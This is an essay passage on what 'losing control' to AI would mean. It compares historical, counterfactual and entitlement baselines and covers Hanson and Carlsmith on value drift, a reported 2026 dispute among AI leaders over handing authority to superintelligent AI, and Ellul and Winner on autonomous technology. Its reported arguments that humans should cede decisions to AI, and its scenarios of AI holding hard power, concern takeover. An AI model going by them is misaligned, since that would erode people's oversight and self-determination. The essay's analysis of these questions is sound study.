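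People may still have control to lose even if humanity has never controlled its future collectively. The tenants of a block of flats may have no residents' association and make no decisions together, but they would still lose control of their homes if a stranger changed all the locks one night. Similarly, "humanity" in the warnings about AI can be read as shorthand for the many people, firms and governments that each control something. On this reading, the baseline is real, but control is very unequally distributed. The baseline also excludes control over the combined result of all their separate decisions, which Garfinkel says nobody has ever chosen.

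### Humanity "in the driver's seat"

Ord's comparison with chimpanzees suggests another sense in which humanity is in control. What happens to chimpanzees depends largely on what people decide, whereas no other species decides what happens to people. This difference is important, but it shows only that nobody else controls humanity's future, which would also be true if humanity didn't control it either.

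Chin and colleagues make the stronger claim that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, both in setting goals and in achieving them. They acknowledge that nobody is in charge of humanity, that it has never spelled out its objectives, and that no one designed a control loop for it. In their view, its goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. They treat mathematics similarly. Mathematicians never formally adopted the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but anyone who watches them work can infer it.

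Chin and colleagues draw much of their support from the history of religion. In the third century, during the Plague of Cyprian, Christians in Rome cared for the sick while pagans left them for dead. More people survived as a result, and Christianity began to flourish. Judaism banned pork in a region where pigs were hard to rear, and Hinduism banned beef in one where cows were worth more for work and milk than for meat. Chin and colleagues regard these as cases of societies setting themselves beneficial goals. But a practice spreading because its followers do better is what Lee and Assadi mean by evolution. Farming spread that way too. The religious examples also concern particular societies, whose goals often conflicted with those of their neighbours.

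A deeper difficulty is that if observers infer humanity's goals from what humanity does, it will seem to achieve its goals whatever happens. Chin and colleagues partly avoid this by counting wars as counterproductive, but they then need a way to know what humanity wants without looking at the results. This is easy for mathematicians, because they agree on what they are trying to do, but the world's eight billion people have no such agreement.

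The modern examples are better because the goals are explicit. Chin and colleagues say that the United Nations can be said to have acted for humanity when it set the Millennium Development Goals and the Sustainable Development Goals, and that a large proportion of humanity agreed to treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. These examples show that humanity has ways to set goals, but control also requires achieving them, and that record is mixed. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and worldwide emissions kept rising. The world did meet the Millennium Goal of halving extreme poverty, but much of the fall came from economic growth in China that began two decades before the goal was set. Chin and colleagues don't count outcomes that would have happened anyway, so only part of that success is evidence of control. Their best example is the ban on chemicals that destroy the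 ozone layer, where governments noticed a danger, agreed on a response and carried it out.

### Some control without full control

In *On the emergence of history's reins* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas take a position between the critics and Ord. They think people steer well on small and medium scales, as when they put up a building or run a mass vaccination campaign, but badly on very large ones. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for for their great-great-grandchildren. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three barriers: people understand little about the long-run effects of their actions, many care more about the near future, and people find it hard to work together. But these are barriers "only of degree", because people have some foresight, concern for the distant future and ability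 to coordinate.

They list several deliberate attempts to shape the world, including the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, the rise of communism and the creation of the internet. Some succeeded, partly because of the people behind them. But the number and competence of supporters and opponents do not explain the results well, and all the attempts had important consequences that nobody expected. Most of these are examples of influence more than control. The framers of the US constitution have affected American politics for over two centuries, but many of them detested political parties, which still formed within a decade.

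Smallpox, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also mention, is a clearer case of control. The member states of the World Health Organization set out to eradicate the disease. Health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, and in 1980 the organisation declared it eradicated. The goal was explicit, people checked the results and adjusted the methods, and the disease would not have disappeared by itself. Governments acting together did this for the whole species, though humanity did not act as a single agent.

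More control on this scale need not mean more control for everyone. C. S. Lewis warned in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that if "humanity" ever gained full control over itself, that control would belong to a ruling minority, the "Conditioners", who could shape later generations as they pleased. The reply in a discussion of the comparison under *The Choice Transition*, the essay's other title, was that there need not be a ruling minority. People with different preferences could steer together if they were good enough at foreseeing problems and coordinating to avoid them. That is possible, but the smallpox campaign had the unusual advantage that almost nobody wanted to keep smallpox.

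These cases show where the four-step argument goes wrong. If control over the future means choosing what the world will be like in 150 years, humanity has never had it, but then the second premise misdescribes most of the warnings, which are about extinction or about people losing their say in important decisions. If control means something more modest, such as being able to spot a common danger and sometimes remove it, the warnings may well be about that, but humanity has had some control of this kind. The argument seems to work only when "control" changes its meaning between the second premise and the third. Ord's "We can choose our future" makes this mistake easy to make, since it sounds like a claim to the more demanding kind of control.

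People can lose control even if they never had much, just as a person with poor eyesight can go blind. The critics are right, though, that people can't lose more control than they had. If people's ability to steer on the largest scale is as slight as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think, a warning based on past control must rest mainly on what people control at smaller scales, such as their machines, their institutions and their own lives.

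## Loss measured against the past, the alternative, the possible and the rightful

People can sensibly speak of losing what they would otherwise have gained, although the four-step argument starts from the premise that they can lose only what they once had. A runner who leads until she trips ten metres from the line may well say she lost the gold medal, because she is comparing what happened with what would have happened, not with how things stood that morning. People who warn about losing control to AI can make the same kind of comparison.

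### Four baselines

Philosophers have studied such comparisons mainly to define harm. On the historical account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before, and on the counterfactual account, if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The two accounts usually give the same answer. For example, someone who falls and breaks a leg is worse off than she was the day before and than she would have been if she hadn't fallen. The answers can differ when things were already getting better or worse.

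The historical account can miss the harm done by preventing an improvement. Suppose a colonial governor sets up an elected council with a few minor powers while cancelling a referendum that would have brought independence. The colonists have more say than they had the year before, so on this account he hasn't harmed them.

The counterfactual account has trouble with backup causes. If a company releases an AI system that takes control away from people, but a rival would have released a similar one a month later, the company has deprived people of only a month of control. The same would be true of the rival if it had gone first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit responds to such cases by asking what several acts do together. Here that means comparing the outcome with a future in which nobody builds such a system. The economist Robin Hanson recommends much the same exercise on his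 blog, *Overcoming Bias*, to anyone who wants to appreciate a future with AI. But a future without such systems would differ from the present, because someone would have to stop every company and government from ever building them, and people who could do that would have far more control over the course of technology than anyone has now.

Arguments about AI also compare the outcome with what people could have attained. This baseline is a poor measure of loss, because nearly everyone falls short of it nearly all the time. A girl who could have become a surgeon or a concert violinist, for example, does not lose those two careers by becoming a geologist.

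Finally, one can measure loss against the control people are entitled to. This requires some agreement about entitlements, which is often what people are arguing about. American slaveholders had much less control over other people after 1865 than before, and much less than they would have had without abolition. They were never entitled to that control, but showing this takes a moral argument rather than a measurement of how much control they had.

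An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose we could measure people's control over the future on a scale from 0 to 100. In the past they had 20. Without AI, they would have got better at coordinating and could expect to reach 50. The most they could have reached is 80. With AI, they end up at 35.

| Baseline | Control at the baseline | Control with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
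| What people had before | 20 | 35 | A gain of 15 |
| What they would have had without AI | 50 | 35 | A loss of 15 |
| What they could have attained | 80 | 35 | A shortfall of 45 |
| What they are entitled to | Depends on a moral theory | 35 | Depends on a moral theory |

Two people could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether humanity had lost control. The argument that nobody can lose what they never had affects only the first row, because even if past control were 0, the loss of 15 and the shortfall of 45 would stay the same.

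The counterfactual baseline can also weaken the warnings. If war or bad government would have reduced control to 10 without AI, then 35 with AI is a gain of 25. Anyone who says AI will take away control that people would otherwise have had is therefore also forecasting what would happen without AI, and hardly anyone spells that forecast out.

### A chance that nobody took

Garfinkel argued that no generation has really chosen the future. One reply is that AI could still destroy humanity's *potential* to control it. This holds even if humanity has never had control, as long as the potential exists and AI threatens it.

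The law treats some lost chances as real losses. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman sued a theatre manager for not giving her a fair opportunity to attend the final round of a contest. Fifty finalists were competing for 12 stage engagements, and nobody could say whether she would have won one. Although she had never had an engagement, she did have a place in the final, and the Court of Appeal upheld damages of £100.

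Whether humanity has anything comparable depends on what kind of potential this is. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play, and she would lose it if she injured her hands. A child who has never touched a piano has only the potential to learn. An injury could take that away too, but how much he would lose depends on whether he would ever have had lessons.

Humanity is more like the child. If Collins is right that a group this large and unorganised cannot make decisions, people could not start controlling the long-run future just by choosing to. They would first have to build institutions that could decide for everyone, and they might never do so. So people can have and lose a potential they never used, but its value depends on how likely they were to use it.

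Suppose that without AI humanity had an even chance of learning to coordinate and reaching 80, and would otherwise have stayed at 20. The average, 50, is the figure for the expected future without AI. The loss of 15 therefore already includes the lost chance of reaching 80, and counting the shortfall of 45 as a further loss would count that chance twice. Someone could answer that the potential is valuable even if nobody ever uses it, just as many people value the right to emigrate although they plan to stay. But that is a claim about what people are entitled to, and it needs a separate defence.

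### The first and last chance

A stronger version of the reply is that AI will take control one way or the other, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control of its future. On this view, the right comparison is between handling AI well and handling it badly, rather than with a future without AI, because AI creates the opportunity.

The person who put this to Garfinkel conceded that it is less likely to be true than the weaker version, because it claims more. They still thought it might be important enough to justify doing most work on AI risk on the assumption that it is true. That may be a sensible way to set priorities, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

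"First" is an exaggeration if it covers any kind of control, because people had enough control to eradicate smallpox. It is more plausible if it means control over the whole direction of history. "Last" assumes that whatever AI systems set up will endure. Hanson doubts that AIs would form a united front, just as clever people have never banded together against everyone else. If he is right, competing AIs might be no better at steering history than people have been, and nobody would have taken control.

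The claim that AI will take control "one way or the other" is more problematic because it implies that people are too badly coordinated to stop the transition. If they cannot stop it, they may not be able to steer it either. Steering could be easier than stopping it, since a few developers might determine what the first very powerful systems are like without anyone else's agreement. But then it is misleading to call the opportunity humanity's, because it belongs to those developers.

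Shaping the transition once would also be a strange kind of control. A man who writes a will decides who gets his house, but he has no say in what his heir later does with it. Chin and colleagues count the ability to replace goals that no longer seem worthwhile as part of control. By that standard, people would take control only if they could still change their minds after the transition.

### Hanson on drifting values

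Some people fear that AI will fill the future with values that nobody alive today would recognise. Whether they would lose anything depends partly on whether they were ever entitled to decide what their descendants would value. Hanson thinks the fear singles out AI unfairly. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes people's readiness to "other" AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which is stronger because people know so little about what future AIs will be like.

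The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has reconstructed Hanson's argument. People fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both. He expects companies to design AIs for roles that people now fill, so that AIs will think and act roughly as people do, and he expects laws and social incentives to restrain them. He also argues that human values have changed enormously and would keep changing without AI, driven more by competition, chance and economic growth than by reflection. On this account, someone who accepts strange human descendants but dreads strange artificial ones is favouring their own kind.

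Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds similarly to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He paraphrases them as saying that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. Hanson replies that natural selection produced people too, and future people will live in very different circumstances, so the premise is equally a reason to worry about them.

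Carlsmith accepts that human values may drift a long way, but he thinks Hanson draws the wrong conclusion. If future humans' values would drift until their world was worthless by our standards, we have reason to worry about future humans too, and perhaps to try to influence their values. That drift would not make the same outcome acceptable when AI causes it.

Hanson's supporters can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't produce someone with different values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad they hadn't fixed our values. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing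 its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson says that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after careful thought, and their example gives us no reason to be relaxed about our own descendants.

Carlsmith thinks there is something uncomfortable about people trying to dictate the values of the future, and that people who work on AI alignment should feel that discomfort too. He doesn't conclude that people should dictate those values. He also distinguishes influencing which people come to exist from brainwashing people who already do.

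Hanson is persuasive about values, since a grandmother has no right to grandchildren who share her religion, and it is hard to see why a whole generation would have such a right over the next. But she does have a right not to be killed by her grandchildren or have her house taken by them. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes laws would still protect people if AIs held most of the hard power. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson notes that anyone who thinks AIs would be far less aligned than human descendants must also think those descendants far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changes much faster, and he asks how sure readers are of that. They can be fairly sure, because adults have long been stronger than their elderly parents and have seldom killed them, even when the two generations disagreed about nearly everything, and there is no comparable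 record for AI.

### Control over others

Entitlement also depends on what, or whom, one controls. Outside AI, control isn't always good to have or bad to lose, though Nyholm points out that writers on AI tend to treat it that way. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, whereas controlling another adult, with slavery as the extreme case, is bad in itself.

Nyholm applies both ideas to AI. When an organisation uses an AI system to pursue its own goals, the system may be an extension of the organisation's agency, and keeping it under control is then a kind of self-control. A military unit that loses control of its AI weapons resembles someone who drinks too much and loses control of a car. But if an AI system were a person, or even symbolised one, controlling it could be wrong while giving up control could be unsafe. Nyholm calls this the control dilemma. He doubts that robots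 will ever become persons, so he is mostly concerned with what people would express by owning a very humanlike robot that obeys every command. He advises people to avoid building humanlike robots without a very strong reason, or else to control them in a way that shows some distaste for controlling them.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek makes two objections. First, nobody wants complete control over AI or other people, only "considerable" control at most. A jealous husband may want to decide whom his wife meets, but not how often she blinks. Second, considerable control over another person is often fine. Employers direct employees, teachers direct pupils and generals direct soldiers, and they would be failing in their duties if they didn't. The role limits this control, so an employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion. Vacek therefore asks whether the owner of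 a humanlike robot is more like a reasonable employer or a toxic partner.

Her examples do show that controlling others isn't wrong by default. Most of them, though, have safeguards that a robot would lack. Employees can resign and pupils grow up, but a robot would stay under its owner's control. If AI systems were persons, their position would be closer to a slave's than to an employee's, and people would not be entitled to all the control they now have. Giving up some of it would then be a loss compared with the past, but not a wrong. If AI systems are only tools, this problem doesn't arise.

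### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. The argument often starts with self-driving cars: once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, the argument continues, refusing to hand over control would be irrational, or even unethical.

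Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

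Amodei rejected the report the same day. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks, though Castro says he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements,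 as far as he knew them.

The argument from self-driving cars compares numbers of deaths, not amounts of control. A city might have fewer deaths and less control, and someone could reasonably prefer it. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government helps here, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and voters can still have the cars banned. People who hand over a task keep control at a higher level as long as they can take the task back. But drafting a law, assessing a tax return and advising a judge are also tasks, and if a country handed over enough of them, AI might end up governing it in practice without anyone having decided that it should.

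Consent also matters. A woman who sells her house has less property than before, but nobody has robbed her. It is much less clear who could consent on humanity's behalf to handing over control to AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no one voted for AI companies' attempt to replace people with machines, and that no one would if given the chance.

Accepting a loss of control because it seems inevitable falls short of consenting to it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He said he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will displace people as the driving force of society a "silent consensus". In a lecture described in The Harvard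 Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the view, and pointed out that joblessness is much lower than people who hold it would probably have predicted, given how capable today's systems are. But he conceded that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

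Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but have no better plan. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes a less drastic proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits could prevent a handover only if rival labs kept to them too.

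## The idea that technology already escaped human control

Many people take for granted that rival labs would ignore any agreement to limit AI. The belief that nobody can hold technology back is much older than these labs. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum physics, wrote that the spread of technical civilisation had "gone far beyond any control through human forces". Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner collected many such statements and asked how much truth, if any, they contained.

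### Ellul's "technique"

Winner starts from *The Technological Society* (1954), by the French thinker Jacques Ellul. The book is about technique, which Ellul defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Technique includes railway timetables, advertising campaigns and ways of training salesmen, as well as machines.

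Ellul thought the search for efficiency removes choice, because once people have measured the alternatives, they have nothing left to decide. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, compares this to working out whether 4 is greater than 3. Suppose a factory manager knows two ways of packing boxes, and one takes half as long. She can still choose the slower one, but her firm will lose orders to its competitors. Ellul would call her "a device for recording effects and results", and he thought a machine could do the same job.

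Each improvement creates problems that call for more technique. Productive machines need workers and buyers nearby, so people move to cities, and crowded cities need planning and mass entertainment to make them bearable. Ellul thought a society could not keep the good methods and drop the rest, because they depend on one another.

The first step in Ellul's argument is the weak one, because a calculation gives a single answer only after somebody has decided what to count. A hospital can schedule its operations to save money, shorten waiting times or prevent deaths, and each aim may favour a different schedule. Ellul therefore also has to show that people no longer really choose what to count.

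Ellul did not think technology had always been outside human control. In Heystee's summary of his view, techniques before the late eighteenth century were limited and local, people made little effort to perfect them, and each society fitted them into its own way of life. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, a blog commentary on Winner's book, adds that Ellul denied being a technological determinist and named ancient Greece and medieval Europe as societies that kept technology in its place. Ellul therefore has a historical baseline of human control, which Lee says never existed.

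The idea that technology escaped human control assumes that people once controlled it, which is doubtful. Farming was a technique too, and on Assadi's account it spread for thousands of years whether or not people wanted it. Winner himself remarks that medieval Europe could be called a highly sophisticated technological society going through fairly rapid change. A medieval village may have controlled how it used its ploughs without anyone controlling the course of technology.

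### Three beliefs about mastery

Winner is more careful than Ellul. He points out that calling something "out of control" is interesting only if people expect to control it, and he identifies three beliefs behind that expectation, all of which he finds in doubt. People believe that they understand best the things they have made, that they have firm control over those things, and that technology is a neutral tool whose benefit or harm depends on its users.

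He objects to the first by observing that most people understand very little of the technology they depend on and are helpless when it breaks. This is true of individuals, but it doesn't show that humanity has lost the knowledge, since a tenant who can't repair a lift can usually call someone who can.

Against the second, Winner cites weapons systems, motorways and power networks that seem to grow by their own momentum. His most vivid case is from August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's mobilisation, then had second thoughts and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that the arrangements had taken a year to complete and that nobody could alter them. Yet the historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source for the story, points to evidence that the army could have stopped. If so, the Kaiser lacked control partly because he believed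 his general, and a better-informed ruler might have kept it.

The third belief fails because a technology favours some ways of life over others, however people use it. A town built around the car is a hard place to live without a car, even if every driver is considerate.

### Drift and the technological imperative

Technology can be out of control even if its course is not fixed. Winner describes "technological drift", in which many innovations interact in ways nobody planned and change society in ways nobody can predict. People who might have objected often learn of the effects too late. Winner notes that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists recognised its effects on them as a research question.

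Winner admits that uncertainty about results is nothing new, and quotes the Athenian poet and statesman Solon on the danger in all action. But some unintended effects, such as the rising noise of cities, were easy to foresee. He describes unintended consequences as "not *not* intended", because hardly anyone plans to prevent them. People even count on inventions to do more than their makers planned, since many of the unplanned effects are welcome. He calls this a "voluntary determinism", which makes drift look more like a bad habit people could change than something inevitable.

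The technological imperative is a different mechanism, in which a society that adopts a technology must also supply the conditions it needs to work. Cars need fuel, roads and mechanics. Once people cook, heat and work by electricity, someone has to build enough power stations. Winner attributes this to the logic of wanting something and having chosen a means to it, not to any "occult force". The obligation is therefore conditional. People could give up the car, but doing so becomes harder with every suburb they build.

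### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to fit the means they already have, instead of choosing an end and then looking for a means to it. Reverse adaptation explains how people might stop choosing what to count, which is the step Ellul's argument lacked.

Winner's example is the American college entrance examination. Colleges wanted to know how well schools had educated their applicants. To compare very large numbers of applicants, they used standardised tests that a computer could score. The computer could register only pencil marks in squares, made during a four-hour examination. Students and teachers soon learned what raised scores, and many students spent much of their final year practising it. Essays did not count towards the score, so schools had less reason to teach writing. An official of the testing organisation said teachers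 were warning that schools would not value writing unless the College Board, which ran the tests, required it.

By then, being well educated had partly come to mean being good at the test. The test also seemed valid, because schools were now producing what it measured. Nobody had to decide that writing mattered less for this to happen.

The example also shows that people can notice and resist the process. The College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005, though it dropped the essay for most students in 2021.

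Reverse adaptation could do to a whole society what prison did to the man who learned to want only what his guards allowed.

### "What governs?"

Political scientists usually ask who governs. Winner thinks they should also ask what governs, meaning which conditions and requirements would constrain anyone in power. If a country depends on electricity and demand is about to exceed supply, an energy minister will probably look for more power stations, whatever their politics or profession. On this view, a ruling elite may have "a comfortable seat for the ride" but little control over the direction.

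Winner thinks technology can be hard to steer without having a will of its own, because people want, think and decide at every step. Stories about living machines interest him because the life in the machines is human life that people have put there. His model is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which the inventor runs away from his creature as soon as it opens its eyes, and his neglect leads to disaster. Winner likewise regards technology as an unfinished creation that its makers have failed to look after, which leaves open the possibility that they could start.

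### Objections and replies

Critics say that Ellul treats technique as a thing with powers of its own. The Frailest Thing recounts that the historian Leo Marx made a similar complaint in 2010 about the word "technology". Marx wrote that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," and thought the word hid the relations between people that determine who uses machines and for what.

Winner replies that social scientists talk about "society" and "bureaucracy" in the same way and could hardly do otherwise. This is fair as long as someone can translate the shorthand. "The bureaucracy rejected my application" means that a clerk applied a rule. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without", one of Ellul's typical sentences, could mean that firms which put other values before efficiency go bankrupt, which one can check. Heystee tries to rewrite Ellul as describing people who perform technical operations,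 but concedes that this is not always possible, especially for the autonomy of technique, which is the conclusion the whole argument is meant to support.

The theory is also hard to test. Winner himself calls Ellul's arguments "totally nonfalsifiable", because Ellul counts even planning and public opinion, which might restrain technique, as products of technique. Winner's own claims are easier to test. He suggests that if a large technical system matters to society and needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its value. His example is NASA, which proposed a space shuttle and other projects after it had reached the Moon. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later, so politicians had kept a good deal of control over its size.

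A third group of critics thinks that talk of autonomous technology hides the powerful people who control it. Karl Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster but insisted that the capitalist was its master. Workers had lost control to the capitalist, but humans had not lost it altogether. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, similarly wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men".

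Winner answers that whoever is in charge will have to take roughly the same steps to keep large systems running. Lenin, for instance, wanted Soviet factories to adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of managing labour, although he thought capitalists used them brutally. So very different rulers can choose the same means if they want the same industrial output. But another of Winner's examples suggests that rulers' interests still matter. The Lockheed Aircraft Corporation paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to sell its planes, which would have been a waste of money if technical necessity had already determined the purchases. Winner offers his theory as a supplement to accounts of class and interest, and it works better that way than as a replacement for them.

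### Whether AI is the latest stage of the loss

Heystee uses Ellul's theory to criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, for their warnings that AI may one day escape human control. According to Heystee, they make three mistakes. First, they locate the danger in a particular machine, when it lies in a whole society's drive for efficiency, which cannot be switched off. Second, they assume that people can still steer the development of AI. Third, they treat technology's escape from human control as a future possibility, when it has already happened.

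The second criticism relies on Ellul's claim that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could supply energy. History doesn't support this. The first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb exploded. The reactor was part of the bomb programme, but for a political reason, the war. Heystee also explains image recognition and language software as responses to growing amounts of data, and plays down curiosity and financial incentives. Yet the companies that spent billions on chatbots plainly hoped to earn money from them.

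The argument also has a gap. Heystee defines a thing as out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve them again. But Heystee also says that most people contribute willingly to the technological society because it has shaped what they want. If so, that society doesn't frustrate the purposes they actually have. It may frustrate the purposes they would otherwise have had, but showing this would require knowing what people would want in a society without modern technique.

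Even if Heystee were right about the present, AI could still bring a new loss of control, because people who have no control over the course of technology can still lose control over a particular system. Heystee allows for this by calling technology "out-of-control" but not "rogue", since it doesn't oppose anyone, and by accepting that a rogue superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Heystee objects that warnings about the future distract people from the present.

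AI more plausibly continues an earlier loss of control, but that loss must then have been partial. If people already had no control over the course of technology, AI could not take any away, and Heystee would have little reason to treat the problem as urgent. Ellul allowed that society's direction might change if enough individuals took a stand. Winner goes further and readily grants that people choose many technological changes.

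His mechanisms also readily apply to AI. An office might first use a language model for its routine reports, then redesign its other work so that the model can do it, and finally judge its staff by how much of the redesigned work they produce. This would be reverse adaptation, even though everyone involved could switch the model off.

Even the specialists who build large neural networks do not fully understand them, and in this respect AI goes beyond most of what Winner described. Few people in 1977 could have explained a telephone exchange, but its engineers could. Winner did foresee an exception, quoting the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote that programmers might set up evolving systems whose limits they could not understand.

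That is a decline from a baseline that existed. There is much less evidence of a decline in control over the course of technology as a whole. Winner's cases show that people lacked control at particular moments, but not that earlier generations had more of it.

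## Whether competition and discovery fix the course of technology

People could in principle stop the drift Winner describes. Technological determinists think people could at most delay it, even if they wanted to stop it. Determinists claim that technology follows a largely fixed path and that it determines the form of society. These two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. For example, television might have been bound to arrive in the 20th century even if each country was free to decide who ran its stations.

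In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) examined the two claims separately. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist.

### A fixed sequence of inventions

Heilbroner believed that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and nuclear power after electricity, because technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He applied this only to societies that want to develop new ways of producing things. He offered three pieces of evidence but said they were not proof.

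The first is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Without Hall, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. So an individual inventor can do little to prevent an invention that other people are also looking for. But Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry and hope to sell to the same kind of buyer, so we can't infer from their case what happens in a society that isn't looking for the invention. Heilbroner himself says that the direction of progress depends partly on what a society rewards. Machines with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where neither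 the government nor buyers showed much interest, but succeeded in America, where the government supported them.

His second piece of evidence is that technology makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine requires large, accurately sized iron cylinders. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble making the piston fit.

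This shows that some sequences are impossible, but not that only one is possible. Suppose that of four inventions, A, B, C and D, B requires A and D requires C. Those two requirements reduce the number of possible orders from 24 to six. The choice among the remaining orders can matter a great deal. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the example of the seat belt in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The seat belt did not depend on the combustion engine, so people could have developed it before cars instead of decades after.

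Heilbroner's third piece of evidence is that many scientists would be willing to predict technological capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. Their willingness doesn't show that they would be right, and he mentions a catalogue of embarrassing mistakes. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that technology's course is fixed, because people can also predict what they intend to do. A railway timetable is fairly accurate because the railway controls the trains. Dafoe cites Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a trend that nobody seems to decide. But chipmakers planned their products around that trend for decades, which helped keep it going.

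The evidence supports the view that inventions come in a rough order in societies that want them. Heilbroner claimed little more than that, but this is much weaker than the claim that technology follows a single avenue.

### How far technology fixes the form of society

Heilbroner was also cautious about Marx's half of the theory. He agreed that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen could work a hand-mill at home and largely choose their hours, whereas a steam-mill needed people at the factory whenever the machinery was running. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries without capitalists. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial *manager*.

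Farming offers similar evidence. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that rice growers need a large group to run the irrigation and agree on when to drain the fields, while wheat suits family farms. The crop therefore affects how people live, but either a landlord or an elected committee could run the irrigation, and the difference would probably matter to the tenants.

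It is also easy to overstate a machine's effects. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, even though Japanese offices employed women and hardly used typewriters. Heilbroner therefore recommended what William James called "soft determinism". He was confident that the computer would bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't tell whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar.

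### Dafoe's mechanism

Neither claim explains why a society cannot decline a technology it dislikes. In 2015 Dafoe proposed an explanation he called military–economic adaptationism. He summed it up in the interview with 80,000 Hours by saying that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it. But if one group adopts it and grows richer or better armed as a result, the others must either adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. In the long run, only ways of life that can compete survive, whether or not anyone prefers them. According to Assadi, farming spread this way.

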